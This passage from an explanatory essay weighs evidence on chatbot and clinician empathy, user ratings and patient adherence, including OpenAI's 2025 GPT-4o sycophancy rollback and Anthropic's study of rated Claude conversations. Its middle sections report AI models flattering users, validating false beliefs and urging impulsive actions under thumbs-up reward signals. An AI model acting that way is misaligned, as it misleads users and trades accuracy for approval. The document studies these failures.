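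A second review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), pooled four studies and found a difference of 1.02. It found no study of long-term trust. In *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a commentary on the review, Mishuris, Murray and Pandita (2026) object that scores for isolated written answers leave out much of clinical empathy, such as timing, correcting misunderstandings and responding as a patient's feelings change. They are more worried that, in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (2024), patients gave high ratings to some answers that expert reviewers had flagged as potentially harmful.

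High quality scores don't guarantee accuracy either. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which used health professionals' questions about drug treatment, ChatGPT's answers contained factual errors three to eight times as often as physicians' did. Those questions were harder than most on a public forum, so the result doesn't overturn the Ayers scores, but it does show that the chatbot's advantage depends on what people ask.

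Studies of later models give mixed results. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on health questions from Reddit. Assessors again rated physicians' replies lower than the models', including on empathy, and rated GPT-5 less empathic than Gemini. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026) had 30 health professionals rate explanations about end-of-life care. For empathy, 42% of explanations by AI alone scored 4 or more, as did 43% of those by physicians alone and 85% of AI drafts that physicians had revised.

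### A well-liked template

If raters reward particular phrases, chatbots should converge on them. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* tested for this by dividing replies into ten "tactics" and looking for recurring sequences. The tactics included validation, paraphrasing, advice, questions and accounts of the writer's own experience.

Most of the models' replies followed one pattern. They opened by restating the person's problem and validating the feeling, sometimes after expressing sympathy. They then gave advice and information, often returned to validation or encouragement, and gave more advice. In the first study, this template matched 83% to 90% of the replies from each model and 40% of those from the paid writers. The team had built the template on those same replies, so they tested it again on newer models and new posts. It matched 60% to 83% of the models' replies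 but only 6% of replies by Reddit users.

People also mentioned their own experience and asked questions, which the models seldom or never did. In the second study, 68% of the Reddit users' replies mentioned the user's own experience, while none of the models' replies in the first study did. A chatbot has no illness or bereavement of its own to mention, but it could ask follow-up questions.

The paper suggests that the template explains the models' high ratings. That is plausible, but the models' replies differ from human ones in other ways, such as fluency. The usual way of collecting ratings would also tend to hide any drawback of repetition, since a validating opening may seem thoughtful the first time but not when someone reads it every day.

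The template fits the idea that ratings shape style, but the comparison can't show that ratings caused the template. The tests on small open models showed that imitating example replies can have the same effect.

### The same words under another name

Several experiments have kept the text fixed and changed only the stated author. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical answers to four medical questions, attributed to a physician, an AI or a physician working with an AI. Both labels that mentioned AI lowered ratings for empathy and reliability, with standardised differences of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. People who saw these labels also said they were less willing to follow the advice, though no less able to understand it.

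Reis and colleagues also offered participants a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. The link was saved by 19.3% of the physician group, 18.5% of the AI group and 22.9% of the combined group, and the differences were not significant. Saving a link may show only curiosity, but lower ratings don't necessarily mean less use.

The label effect also appears in emotional support. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises nine studies by Rubin and colleagues in which 6,282 participants rated identical AI replies as more empathic when they believed a person had written them. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) varied both the real and the stated author of written advice, as Ruben and colleagues did. Advice from a language model scored 0.53 standard deviations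 higher for quality, and a human label added 0.26. In both this experiment and that of Ruben and colleagues, the real author affected ratings at least twice as much as the stated author.

The penalty does not always cancel the advantage. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), observers rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones even when they knew which replies were AI-written. In a separate experiment, AI replies also scored higher than those of trained crisis responders.

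The AI label matters less for preference datasets than these results might suggest, because raters there usually compare two replies from language models, and any dislike of AI applies equally to both. For the same reason, raters' preference for a chatbot's reply over a hurried physician's is weak evidence about whether they would choose a warm chatbot reply over an equally detailed plain one.

### Rated higher, chosen less often

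Unlike the studies above, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) let participants choose whose words they would read. Participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They picked a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or "AI", read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it on a seven-point scale. In the fourth study, participants described events from their own lives and later received replies written for them.

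| Study | Participants | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined situations | 152 online | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2. Imagined situations | 196 students | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3. Carefully selected human replies | 195 students | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4. Participants' own experiences | 148 online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

In the first study, AI replies led on a measure that combined empathy with feeling comforted, validated and similar reactions. In the other three studies, they led in empathy ratings and also made participants feel more heard. The preference for humans was modest, and about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose AI most of the time.

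Participants also thought the AI replies had taken more effort. Wenger and colleagues suggest that people may have answered as if the AI were a person. Greater perceived effort went with higher empathy ratings, especially for human replies. This might help explain why length matters, if readers take a long message as a sign of effort.

Choosing one source and praising the other can be consistent. Participants chose a sender before they saw the reply, then rated its words. They may have valued another person's attention even when that person wrote less well. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron gives the example of preferring comfort from a close friend who is not especially good at it. The result may also reflect a general reluctance to take advice from machines. Participants rated only the source they had picked each time, so the two sets of ratings come from different occasions.

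Still, a developer would draw opposite conclusions from the two measures. In the second study, 57.8% of people chose the human, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a lead of about 0.31 for the human source. The same people's ratings, which use a different scale, put the AI ahead by 0.83 points. A high empathy rating shows that people thought well of a reply once they had it, but not that they wanted it from that source or wanted it more than the alternatives.

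The choices in a preference dataset are closer to preferences than such ratings are, because raters see both replies before deciding. But raters can choose only between those replies, so the dataset doesn't show whether someone would rather have heard from a friend or their own doctor. Ratings from live chatbots also leave out everyone who went to a person instead, since they come only from people who had already chosen to ask a chatbot.

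## Thumbs-up data from ChatGPT and Claude

Users of a live chatbot rate replies to their own questions, usually one at a time with no alternative to compare. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it, and partly blamed a new use of these ratings in training. In January 2026 researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere reported which kinds of conversations Claude's users had rated highly.

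### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. A week later, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

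OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once. They score replies for correctness, helpfulness, safety, how much users like them and fit with the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. Each signal has a weight that affects what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes the update's changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not explain what that primary signal measures.

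A modest shift in the weights given to two signals can reverse which reply training favours, even if each signal's scores stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below a plain one, while the thumbs signal scores it 1.5 points above. If thumbs count for 30% of the total, the flattering reply scores 0.25 points lower overall (0.7 × −1 + 0.3 × 1.5). If they count for 50%, it scores 0.25 points higher. With β at 4, as in the earlier toy example, the flattering reply's share of the output rises from 27% to 73%.

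### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI's automated tests of the model looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their ratings, their choices between replies and how they used it. These users seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to return to this version daily.

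An A/B test like this is a weak check on a model trained with thumbs ratings, because the test uses those ratings as one of its measures. A model that has learned to get a thumbs-up will tend to do well even if its answers haven't improved.

Staff who tried the model by hand were less happy. According to OpenAI, some testers said it "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report, however, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said this team had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

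In both accounts, managers followed favourable user data despite staff members' doubts. OpenAI later described this as "the wrong call". On Sunday 27 April it reduced the problem by changing ChatGPT's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### How much the thumbs ratings explain

OpenAI said that it had added the thumbs signal, had no release test for sycophancy and had launched the update despite some testers' doubts. It was less certain about what had caused the sycophancy. Among other changes, the update also altered how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations and brought in fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the combination of these changes and the new use of feedback "may have played a part". It thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift towards agreeable replies. It had seen memory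 make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

OpenAI added that each change had looked beneficial on its own. But the company wasn't testing for sycophancy at the time, so any of the changes could still have contributed to it. To find out how much the thumbs signal mattered, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the signal and compare their sycophancy. OpenAI reports no such experiment in its account.

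OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, was less guarded, saying that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, whereas the fuller account three days later called them an additional signal in this update. Both descriptions can be true if earlier models used the ratings in some other way, but outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

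Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer diagnosis from teams inside OpenAI, which examined the failed version and concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But the March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". If the thumbs signal was new in April, it can't explain the March model's behaviour. The tests on small open models showed that imitating example replies is another possible source of sycophancy.

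The episode is therefore good evidence that users can prefer a more sycophantic model in a test, but weaker evidence that their ratings made the model more sycophantic. It also provides little evidence about trust. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's default personality "deeply affects the way you experience and trust it", but neither statement includes data on trust or on how often people followed wrong advice. Returning every day is closer to reliance than a thumbs-up is, though people may return for company or for help with homework.

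### Half a million rated conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt values that were not their own or act in ways that did not reflect their values. They call this risk "disempowerment potential". Their main sample was 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. To analyze ratings, they used a separate set of 563,612 interactions that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025.

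Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as routine coding. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude validates questionable beliefs, leaves misperceptions unchallenged or gives biased information | Claude confirms delusions or makes up information |
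| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks Claude to decide right and wrong ("tell me if I'm a good person") | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude |
| Action distortion | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

These grades describe a risk, so a conversation can get a high grade without doing harm, as when someone asks Claude to make a decision for them and gets a sensible one. On a test set, more than 95% of Opus's grades were within one step of a human's. But the ratings analysis counted only conversations graded moderate or severe, so a one-step difference between mild and moderate could change which conversations it included.

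Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of rated interactions. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, on all three scales, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues found consistent patterns across subjects. The result is therefore less likely to come simply from comparing personal conversations with coding sessions, where users soon find out if an answer doesn't work.

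The team also looked for signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs, or had made judgements or taken actions at odds with their own values. Users still rated conversations with signs of false beliefs above the baseline, but they rated those with signs of distorted judgements or actions well below it. In the main sample, cases of distorted action included people who sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and then regretted it, and the phrase "it wasn't me" recurred.

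Sharma, McCain and colleagues suggest that people can come to believe something false without realising it, and so have no reason to complain. This is close to the problem of trust beyond accuracy, because a user whom Claude has misled may be satisfied. But the way the team identified cases explains part of the difference in ratings between false beliefs and distorted actions. Signs of a false belief included remarks a pleased user would make, such as "you've opened my eyes", while signs of a distorted action often included regret, which a displeased user would express.

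### Other explanations for the high ratings

Some users may have trusted Claude before they rated its replies. The scales for value judgements and actions depend largely on what users do, and someone who lets Claude settle moral questions probably already thinks highly of it and might give a thumbs-up to almost any reply. Users also asked for much of what the classifiers flagged, often with questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", so some may have been pleased because they got what they requested.

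The ratings don't measure how these users would have reacted to a different reply. If Claude agrees that someone's partner is manipulative and the user presses thumbs-up, they might have been just as pleased with a kind reply that suggested another explanation. Experiments that randomly assign people to agreeing or challenging replies can test this. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, so a thumbs-up after 50 exchanges may reflect a useful answer near the end rather than flattery near the beginning.

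Only a minority of users choose to rate their conversations. Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that people are more likely to rate very helpful or very bad conversations, so the sample probably contains too many of both. Someone who followed bad advice and stopped using Claude may never have rated anything.

Timing could also have contributed to the flagged conversations' higher ratings. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. Flagged conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when ratings were generally higher. The team compared their thumbs-up rate with the average for the whole period, so it could have been as much as 3.9 points above that average even if flagged conversations were rated no better than others from the same month.

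A related analysis, with a similar weakness, compared each subject's monthly share of rated conversations with how often those conversations showed disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. This is weak evidence that people seek out such conversations in personal matters, because there were only about 14 monthly figures for each subject, and any two quantities that rise steadily over 14 months will be strongly correlated. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also warn that a positive correlation could appear in some subjects even if users disliked disempowerment in all of them.

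The study's main limitation here is that it did not measure warmth. In the main sample, flattering validation was the most common route to distorted beliefs, and such replies may often have been warm. But the most common route to distorted actions was a complete script, such as a set of messages to a romantic interest with instructions on when to send them, and a reply like that can be entirely businesslike. The ratings suggest that users often like replies that agree with them or make decisions for them, but they are not evidence that users like a caring tone for its own sake.

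The ratings also don't show what Claude learned from them. The study discusses the danger "if such feedback is used to train preference models", but doesn't say that Anthropic uses it this way. The team tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and found no strong preference for disempowering ones.

### Warmth after the rollback

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between personalities. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy at the time of the failed update, so the main gap was in testing. In October 2025 OpenAI added a test for emotional reliance, as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts.

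OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT's tone repeatedly. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, validated users less, and some found it cold. OpenAI responded to feedback that same month by making it warmer, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. The change added remarks such as "Good question". OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but the announcement gave no figures. No rise would fit Chi and colleagues' finding that soothing users is largely separate from endorsing them.

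In November 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5.1 Instant "warmer by default". In February 2026, it gave GPT-5.2 Instant a "more measured and grounded" tone, and three days later it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. By June, it was promoting a new version of GPT-5.5 Instant as "more fun to talk to" (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*).

Users' preferences can affect these decisions without entering training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. If a manager makes a chatbot friendlier to meet such a goal, users' preferences shape the chatbot, as they do through a reward model.

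Since December 2025, users have also been able to ask ChatGPT for more or less warmth (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*). OpenAI's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, describes lower warmth as a more neutral tone with the same length and completeness. But in the page's example, the two versions also give different advice about preparing for a job interview. The warm one opens with "You've got this" and recommends strong stories, practice and curiosity about the team. The neutral one also recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics.

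A reward for one optional style can affect replies to people who never chose it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's overuse of goblin metaphors to training for an optional personality called "Nerdy". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward for that personality scored replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other replies to the same task. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, though, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI also found many replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins in the examples it used to train GPT-5.5.

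Rewards for a warm setting might spread in the same way, though OpenAI hasn't reported this. Researchers could use the goblin audit's method to check thumbs ratings. They would compare replies to the same prompt and see whether a reward based on thumbs scores the warmer ones higher when the advice is equally correct.

ChatGPT now relies more on memory, which is also suspected of contributing to the GPT-4o episode. In May 2026 its default model began drawing more on past chats, uploaded files and connected Gmail accounts, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Users can see some of the context behind an answer, delete outdated memories or hold temporary chats that don't use memory.

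Less is known about the ratings themselves. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback", which could mean training on ratings or acting on complaints. It has not published how much weight it gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in April 2025 or has given them since. In October 2026, PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the revised rules similar to the old ones in philosophy and practice.

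Anthropic wrote in its summary that sycophancy had declined from one generation of Claude to the next but had not disappeared. It announced no change to how it uses ratings. It noted that its safeguards mostly check individual exchanges, so they can miss a pattern that develops over a long conversation.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues recommend training on users' long-term outcomes instead of their immediate satisfaction, which is similar to what OpenAI promised in April 2025. Asking users again after a week might catch messages they regret sending. It would help less with false beliefs, since users who still hold them may be just as satisfied a week later.

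## Clinicians' warmth and whether patients follow advice

Medical researchers have spent decades studying what makes patients act on advice, and not just like it, because many ignore even good advice. *Examining the relationship between healthcare practitioners' communication and patient adherence to treatment* (Keshtkar, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of people with chronic conditions don't take their long-term treatment as prescribed. A kinder manner would be an inexpensive remedy if it improved adherence, the degree to which patients follow agreed medical advice. But most studies measure a clinician's communication as a whole, which includes clear explanations and joint decisions as well as warmth.

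### Communication and adherence

*Physician communication and patient adherence to treatment* (2009), a meta-analysis by Zolnierek and DiMatteo, is the usual starting point. It pooled 106 studies that correlated physicians' communication with patients' adherence and 21 experiments that trained some physicians to communicate better. The average correlation with adherence was 0.19 in the correlational studies and 0.12 in the experiments.

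If half of all patients follow advice, a correlation of 0.19 means that 59.5% of patients with a good communicator follow it, against 40.5% of those with a poor one. The experiments' correlation of 0.12 means that 56% of patients of trained physicians follow it, against 44% of patients of untrained ones. The odds of following advice are 2.16 times as high with a good communicator as with a poor one, and 1.62 times as high with a trained physician as with an untrained one.

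The correlations are weaker evidence than the experiments. A doctor may be friendlier to patients who take their medicine, and a satisfied patient may both praise the doctor and overstate how well they followed the advice. Experiments largely avoid the first problem, but training courses usually teach several skills at once, so the gain in adherence may not come from warmth.

Keshtkar and colleagues reviewed 24 newer studies, published from 2014 to January 2025, and found a wider gap between surveys and trials. In eight surveys, better communication was associated with better adherence (pooled correlation 0.35). In six randomised trials, the standardised difference was 0.42, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.93, so the true effect could be zero or very large. The team rated the certainty of the trial evidence very low.

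One small trial accounts for much of that 0.42. Nurses in Turkey counselled 40 cancer patients using motivational interviewing, which draws out people's own reasons for change. These patients scored 83.0 for adherence, compared with 68.1 for the 40 controls, a standardised difference of about 1.8. Four trials with pharmacists gave a pooled difference of only 0.13, which was not significant. The one trial with physicians had 44 patients and found slightly lower adherence in the group whose doctors had the communication training, but this difference was not significant either.

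A different weakness of the surveys is that 18 of the 24 studies relied on patients' own reports of their adherence. One American study of 2,571 people with high blood pressure used pharmacy refill records instead. It found that the odds of adherence were 1.38 times as high with good communication. The surveys' correlation of 0.35, converted as above, implies odds about 4.3 times as high. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that self-reports exaggerate the link.

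Only two of the 24 studies looked specifically at empathic behaviour, and both were surveys of people with diabetes in Saudi Arabia. None of the six trials tested empathy by itself. Keshtkar and colleagues still call communication training "a worthwhile investment", a conclusion that rests mainly on the surveys.

A larger group of trials gave a clearer result. *Interventions to Improve Communication at Hospital Discharge and Rates of Readmission*, a 2021 meta-analysis, pooled 15 trials with 4,033 patients and found that patients who received these interventions were 24% more likely to follow their treatment 30 days after leaving hospital. The trials showed signs of publication bias, so studies with disappointing results may be missing. The gain also appeared only in trials with older patients. Patients going home with new medicines may benefit mostly from a clear explanation of what to take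 and when, rather than from the clinician's warmth.

### Trials that changed the relationship

Two other meta-analyses study something closer to warmth but don't measure adherence. In *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes*, Kelley, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2014) pooled 13 randomised trials that tried to change how clinicians related to patients. They counted outcomes such as blood pressure, weight loss and pain. They deliberately excluded adherence and satisfaction, because a patient can follow advice or be satisfied without getting better.

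The average effect was small (d = 0.11) but statistically significant. A randomly chosen patient from the improved-relationship group would do better than one from the comparison group about 53% of the time. Kelley and colleagues point out that aspirin's effect on heart attacks is smaller by this measure (0.06). They also excluded trials in which one group got longer appointments, so extra time can't explain the result, though extra length might explain results in comparisons of chatbot and physician replies.

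The cause is harder to identify, because in eight of the 13 trials the improved-relationship group also got something else, such as leaflets or coaching. Kelley and colleagues had planned to study emotional care, which includes warmth, empathy and trust, but found that most trials also changed cognitive care, such as explaining the illness and its treatment.

*Effects of empathic and positive communication in healthcare consultations* (Howick, Moscrop and colleagues, 2018) analysed seven empathy trials as a separate group. In these trials, empathic consultations improved pain, anxiety or satisfaction by 0.18 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32). According to *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations*, a later analysis of the same trials, three concerned chronic pain and the others covered anxiety, distress in cancer patients, irritable bowel syndrome and satisfaction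 with primary care.

Howick and colleagues also looked at trials in which clinicians encouraged patients to expect improvement. This encouragement had a larger effect on psychological outcomes, mostly pain, at 0.43. Unlike a kind tone, a hopeful prediction can turn out to be wrong. The trials that recorded harms found no sign of any, but the clinicians were treating real patients and presumably had some grounds for optimism.

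The trials suggest that empathy makes patients feel slightly better and communication training may make them somewhat more likely to follow advice. No trial in these reviews varied warmth alone and then measured whether patients followed advice.

### Four routes from empathy to adherence

Warmth could affect adherence in several ways. Patients may trust a caring doctor more, or be more willing to mention a side effect or a fear of needles. They may understand the treatment better because they feel able to ask questions. They may also feel like partners in a decision and want to carry it out.

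In a doctoral thesis, *The Effect of Physician Empathy on Patient Outcomes*, Kim (2000) tested several of these routes at once by surveying 550 outpatients at a university hospital in Pusan, South Korea. The patients rated their physician's cognitive empathy (understanding the patient's situation) and affective empathy (responding to feelings), as well as the exchange of information, partnership, trust and the physician's expertise. Two questions measured compliance, Kim's word for adherence.

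Kim then fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions that estimates how strongly each variable predicts the next, holding the others constant. Partnership had the largest total effect on compliance (0.73), followed by affective empathy (0.70), perceived expertise (0.43) and trust (0.22). Satisfaction had no significant effect. In a 2004 article also based on 550 outpatients at a Korean university hospital, Kim, Kaplowitz and Johnston reported that empathy influenced compliance through information exchange, perceived expertise, trust and partnership.

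The ranking is uncertain because patients' ratings of information exchange and partnership had a correlation of 0.91. With that much overlap, a model can barely separate their effects and may give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative one. This may explain why, in the thesis, better information exchange had a negative total effect on compliance (−0.42), as if explaining the treatment made patients less likely to follow it. On its own, information exchange had a positive correlation with compliance (0.25). Trust had a slightly higher correlation with compliance (0.38) than partnership did (0.36). The survey therefore links empathy with compliance but doesn't show which route matters most. Because it was taken at one time, it also can't show that any of the routes is causal.

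In Kim's study, patients who thought their physician responded to their feelings also tended to think the physician more expert (a correlation of 0.76). Kim didn't check whether these physicians were more expert. Caring doctors may also be more competent, but patients could equally be inferring skill from manner.

*The effect of physician-patient collaboration on patient adherence in non-psychiatric medicine* (2009) pooled 48 studies and found a small link between collaboration and adherence (effect size 0.145). In *Exploring patient views of empathic optimistic communication for osteoarthritis in primary care*, patients who watched filmed consultations said that empathy would help them trust a clinician, and that they also wanted the clinician to seem knowledgeable.

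Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues (2017) pooled 47 studies in *Trust in the health care professional and health outcome* and found a correlation of 0.24 between trust and health outcomes. The correlation held for outcomes that patients reported themselves but was close to zero for objective measures. Disclosure is the least tested route here. Kim argues that an empathic physician gets a more reliable history, but the model had no separate measure of how much patients revealed.

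### Saying yes without trust

Social psychologists have found that people say yes to requests for reasons that have little to do with trusting advice. In *Influence*, Robert Cialdini lists liking as one of the main reasons, and names similarity and praise among the things that make people likeable. Burger and colleagues (2004) tested a trivial similarity, a shared birthday, in *What a Coincidence!* A stranger asked students to read an eight-page essay and write a page of comments by the next day. About 62% of those who believed they shared the stranger's birthday agreed, compared with 34% of the others.

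A shared birthday has no bearing on whether a request is reasonable. But the students were doing someone else a favour, whereas a patient who takes a tablet is meant to benefit from it. Liking may have less influence when people have more at stake or must repeat the action every morning for years.

However, following advice can become a favour to the adviser. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) paired strangers as advisers and choosers. Each chooser heard the adviser's recommendation, then picked one of two die-roll lotteries. Lottery A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. But in most versions the adviser got a prize only if the chooser picked lottery B, so most advisers recommended B.

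In the first experiment, some advisers had to disclose this conflict of interest in writing. Disclosure reduced choosers' trust. Among those whose adviser recommended B, agreement that the adviser had put the chooser's interests first fell from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale. Yet across all choosers with a conflicted adviser, the share who picked the worse lottery rose from 42% to 76%.

Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after people who give to a beggar but would have crossed the street to avoid being asked. Once both sides know the adviser will gain, the advice becomes a request for help. Choosers who had seen a disclosure said they felt a stronger desire to help the adviser and were more uncomfortable about refusing. They also liked the adviser slightly less and were less pleased with their choice, so neither affection nor generosity explains the result well.

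The later experiments changed the amount of social pressure:

| What the experiment varied | Less pressure: chose the worse lottery | More pressure: chose the worse lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure by the adviser | No disclosure: 42% | Disclosure: 76% |
| 2. The same, with larger prizes | No disclosure: 30% | Disclosure: 75% |
| 3. Source of the disclosure | Researchers: 53% | Adviser: 75% |
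| 4. Whether the adviser knew the researchers had told the chooser | Did not know: 43% | Knew: 60% |
| 5. Place of the decision, after disclosure | Alone: 42% | In front of the adviser: 71% |
| 6. Disclosure, when only the adviser knew one prize | No disclosure: 55% | Disclosure: 82% |

The third and fourth experiments separate compliance from trust most clearly. Every chooser learned about the conflict, and compliance differed significantly between the groups, but trust did not. Such compliance can be fragile. In the fifth experiment, 43% of the choosers who followed, in front of the adviser, a disclosed recommendation to take B switched to A when they could reconsider alone.

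A follow-up study, *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018), describes a related pressure. In three imagined medical situations and a field experiment with money at stake, people worried that rejecting advice after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest would look like an accusation. A patient who doubts a surgeon's recommendation might agree to the operation because refusing would imply that the surgeon was greedy.

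These experiments used small prizes and strangers who met once, and they did not vary the advisers' warmth. They show that accepting advice doesn't prove that someone trusts it. They also suggest caution in interpreting a patient's agreement during a consultation. A patient may say yes to a likeable doctor and then never fill the prescription, so adherence needs to be measured later, preferably from records.

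### When patients rate their care

Patients also rate their doctors, and hospitals and insurers have used those ratings to judge quality. This practice resembles training a chatbot on users' ratings, and its problems have been documented for longer.

Perceived warmth strongly influences such ratings, or is at least closely associated with them. In *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations*, patients scored general practitioners on the CARE scale, which one of the chatbot comparisons also used. The odds of being satisfied after a face-to-face visit were about 36 times as high for patients who gave scores in the top third as for those in the bottom third. For enablement, a patient's sense that they can understand and manage their illness, the odds were about six times as high. Because the same patients answered all the questions, some of the association probably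 reflects a general good or bad impression of the doctor.

Patient satisfaction doesn't always go with better health. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton et al., 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults that measured satisfaction with five questions, four of them about how well doctors listened, explained, showed respect and gave enough time. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter spent 8.8% more on health care the following year and 9.1% more on prescription drugs, and were more likely to be admitted to hospital. Over an average of nearly four years, their risk of death was 26% higher (confidence interval 5% to 53%).

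One explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments that carry risks. Another is that people with serious illnesses see their doctors more, get to know them and rate them highly, and are also more likely to die. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for health, chronic disease and earlier use of care, and the link between high ratings and death grew stronger when they left out patients in poor health. That weakens the second explanation, but a survey can't record everything a doctor knows about how ill someone is. The ratings also covered a year of care, possibly from several clinicians, and the deaths came up to several years later, so the study can't connect a death with a particular decision.

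Other studies have linked higher satisfaction to better outcomes. Glickman and colleagues (2010) found that heart attack patients were less likely to die in American hospitals with higher satisfaction scores. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) reviewed 55 studies and found that good patient experience was, more often than not, associated with safer and more effective care. *The Patient Experience and Health Outcomes* (Manary and colleagues, 2013) defended patient surveys but argued that they should ask about specific interactions with staff. Given this evidence, the 26% figure is not good evidence that pleasing patients raises their risk of death, though it is a reason not to treat satisfaction as a substitute for health.

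Martinez and colleagues (2018) studied a narrower case in which the unwanted effect is easier to see. They analysed 8,437 telemedicine visits with 85 physicians for respiratory infections, many of which are viral and don't respond to antibiotics. Patients got an antibiotic in 66% of visits. Five-star ratings came from 91% of these patients, compared with 86% of those who got a different prescription and 73% of those who got no prescription.

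A physician who wanted better ratings could learn from these figures to prescribe more, much as a chatbot could learn from thumbs-up ratings to agree more. But the antibiotics may not have caused the satisfaction. Physicians didn't prescribe them at random, and the patients who got them may have had clearer symptoms or received a firmer diagnosis. The study also didn't measure warmth, and some physicians who prescribed nothing may have been curt.

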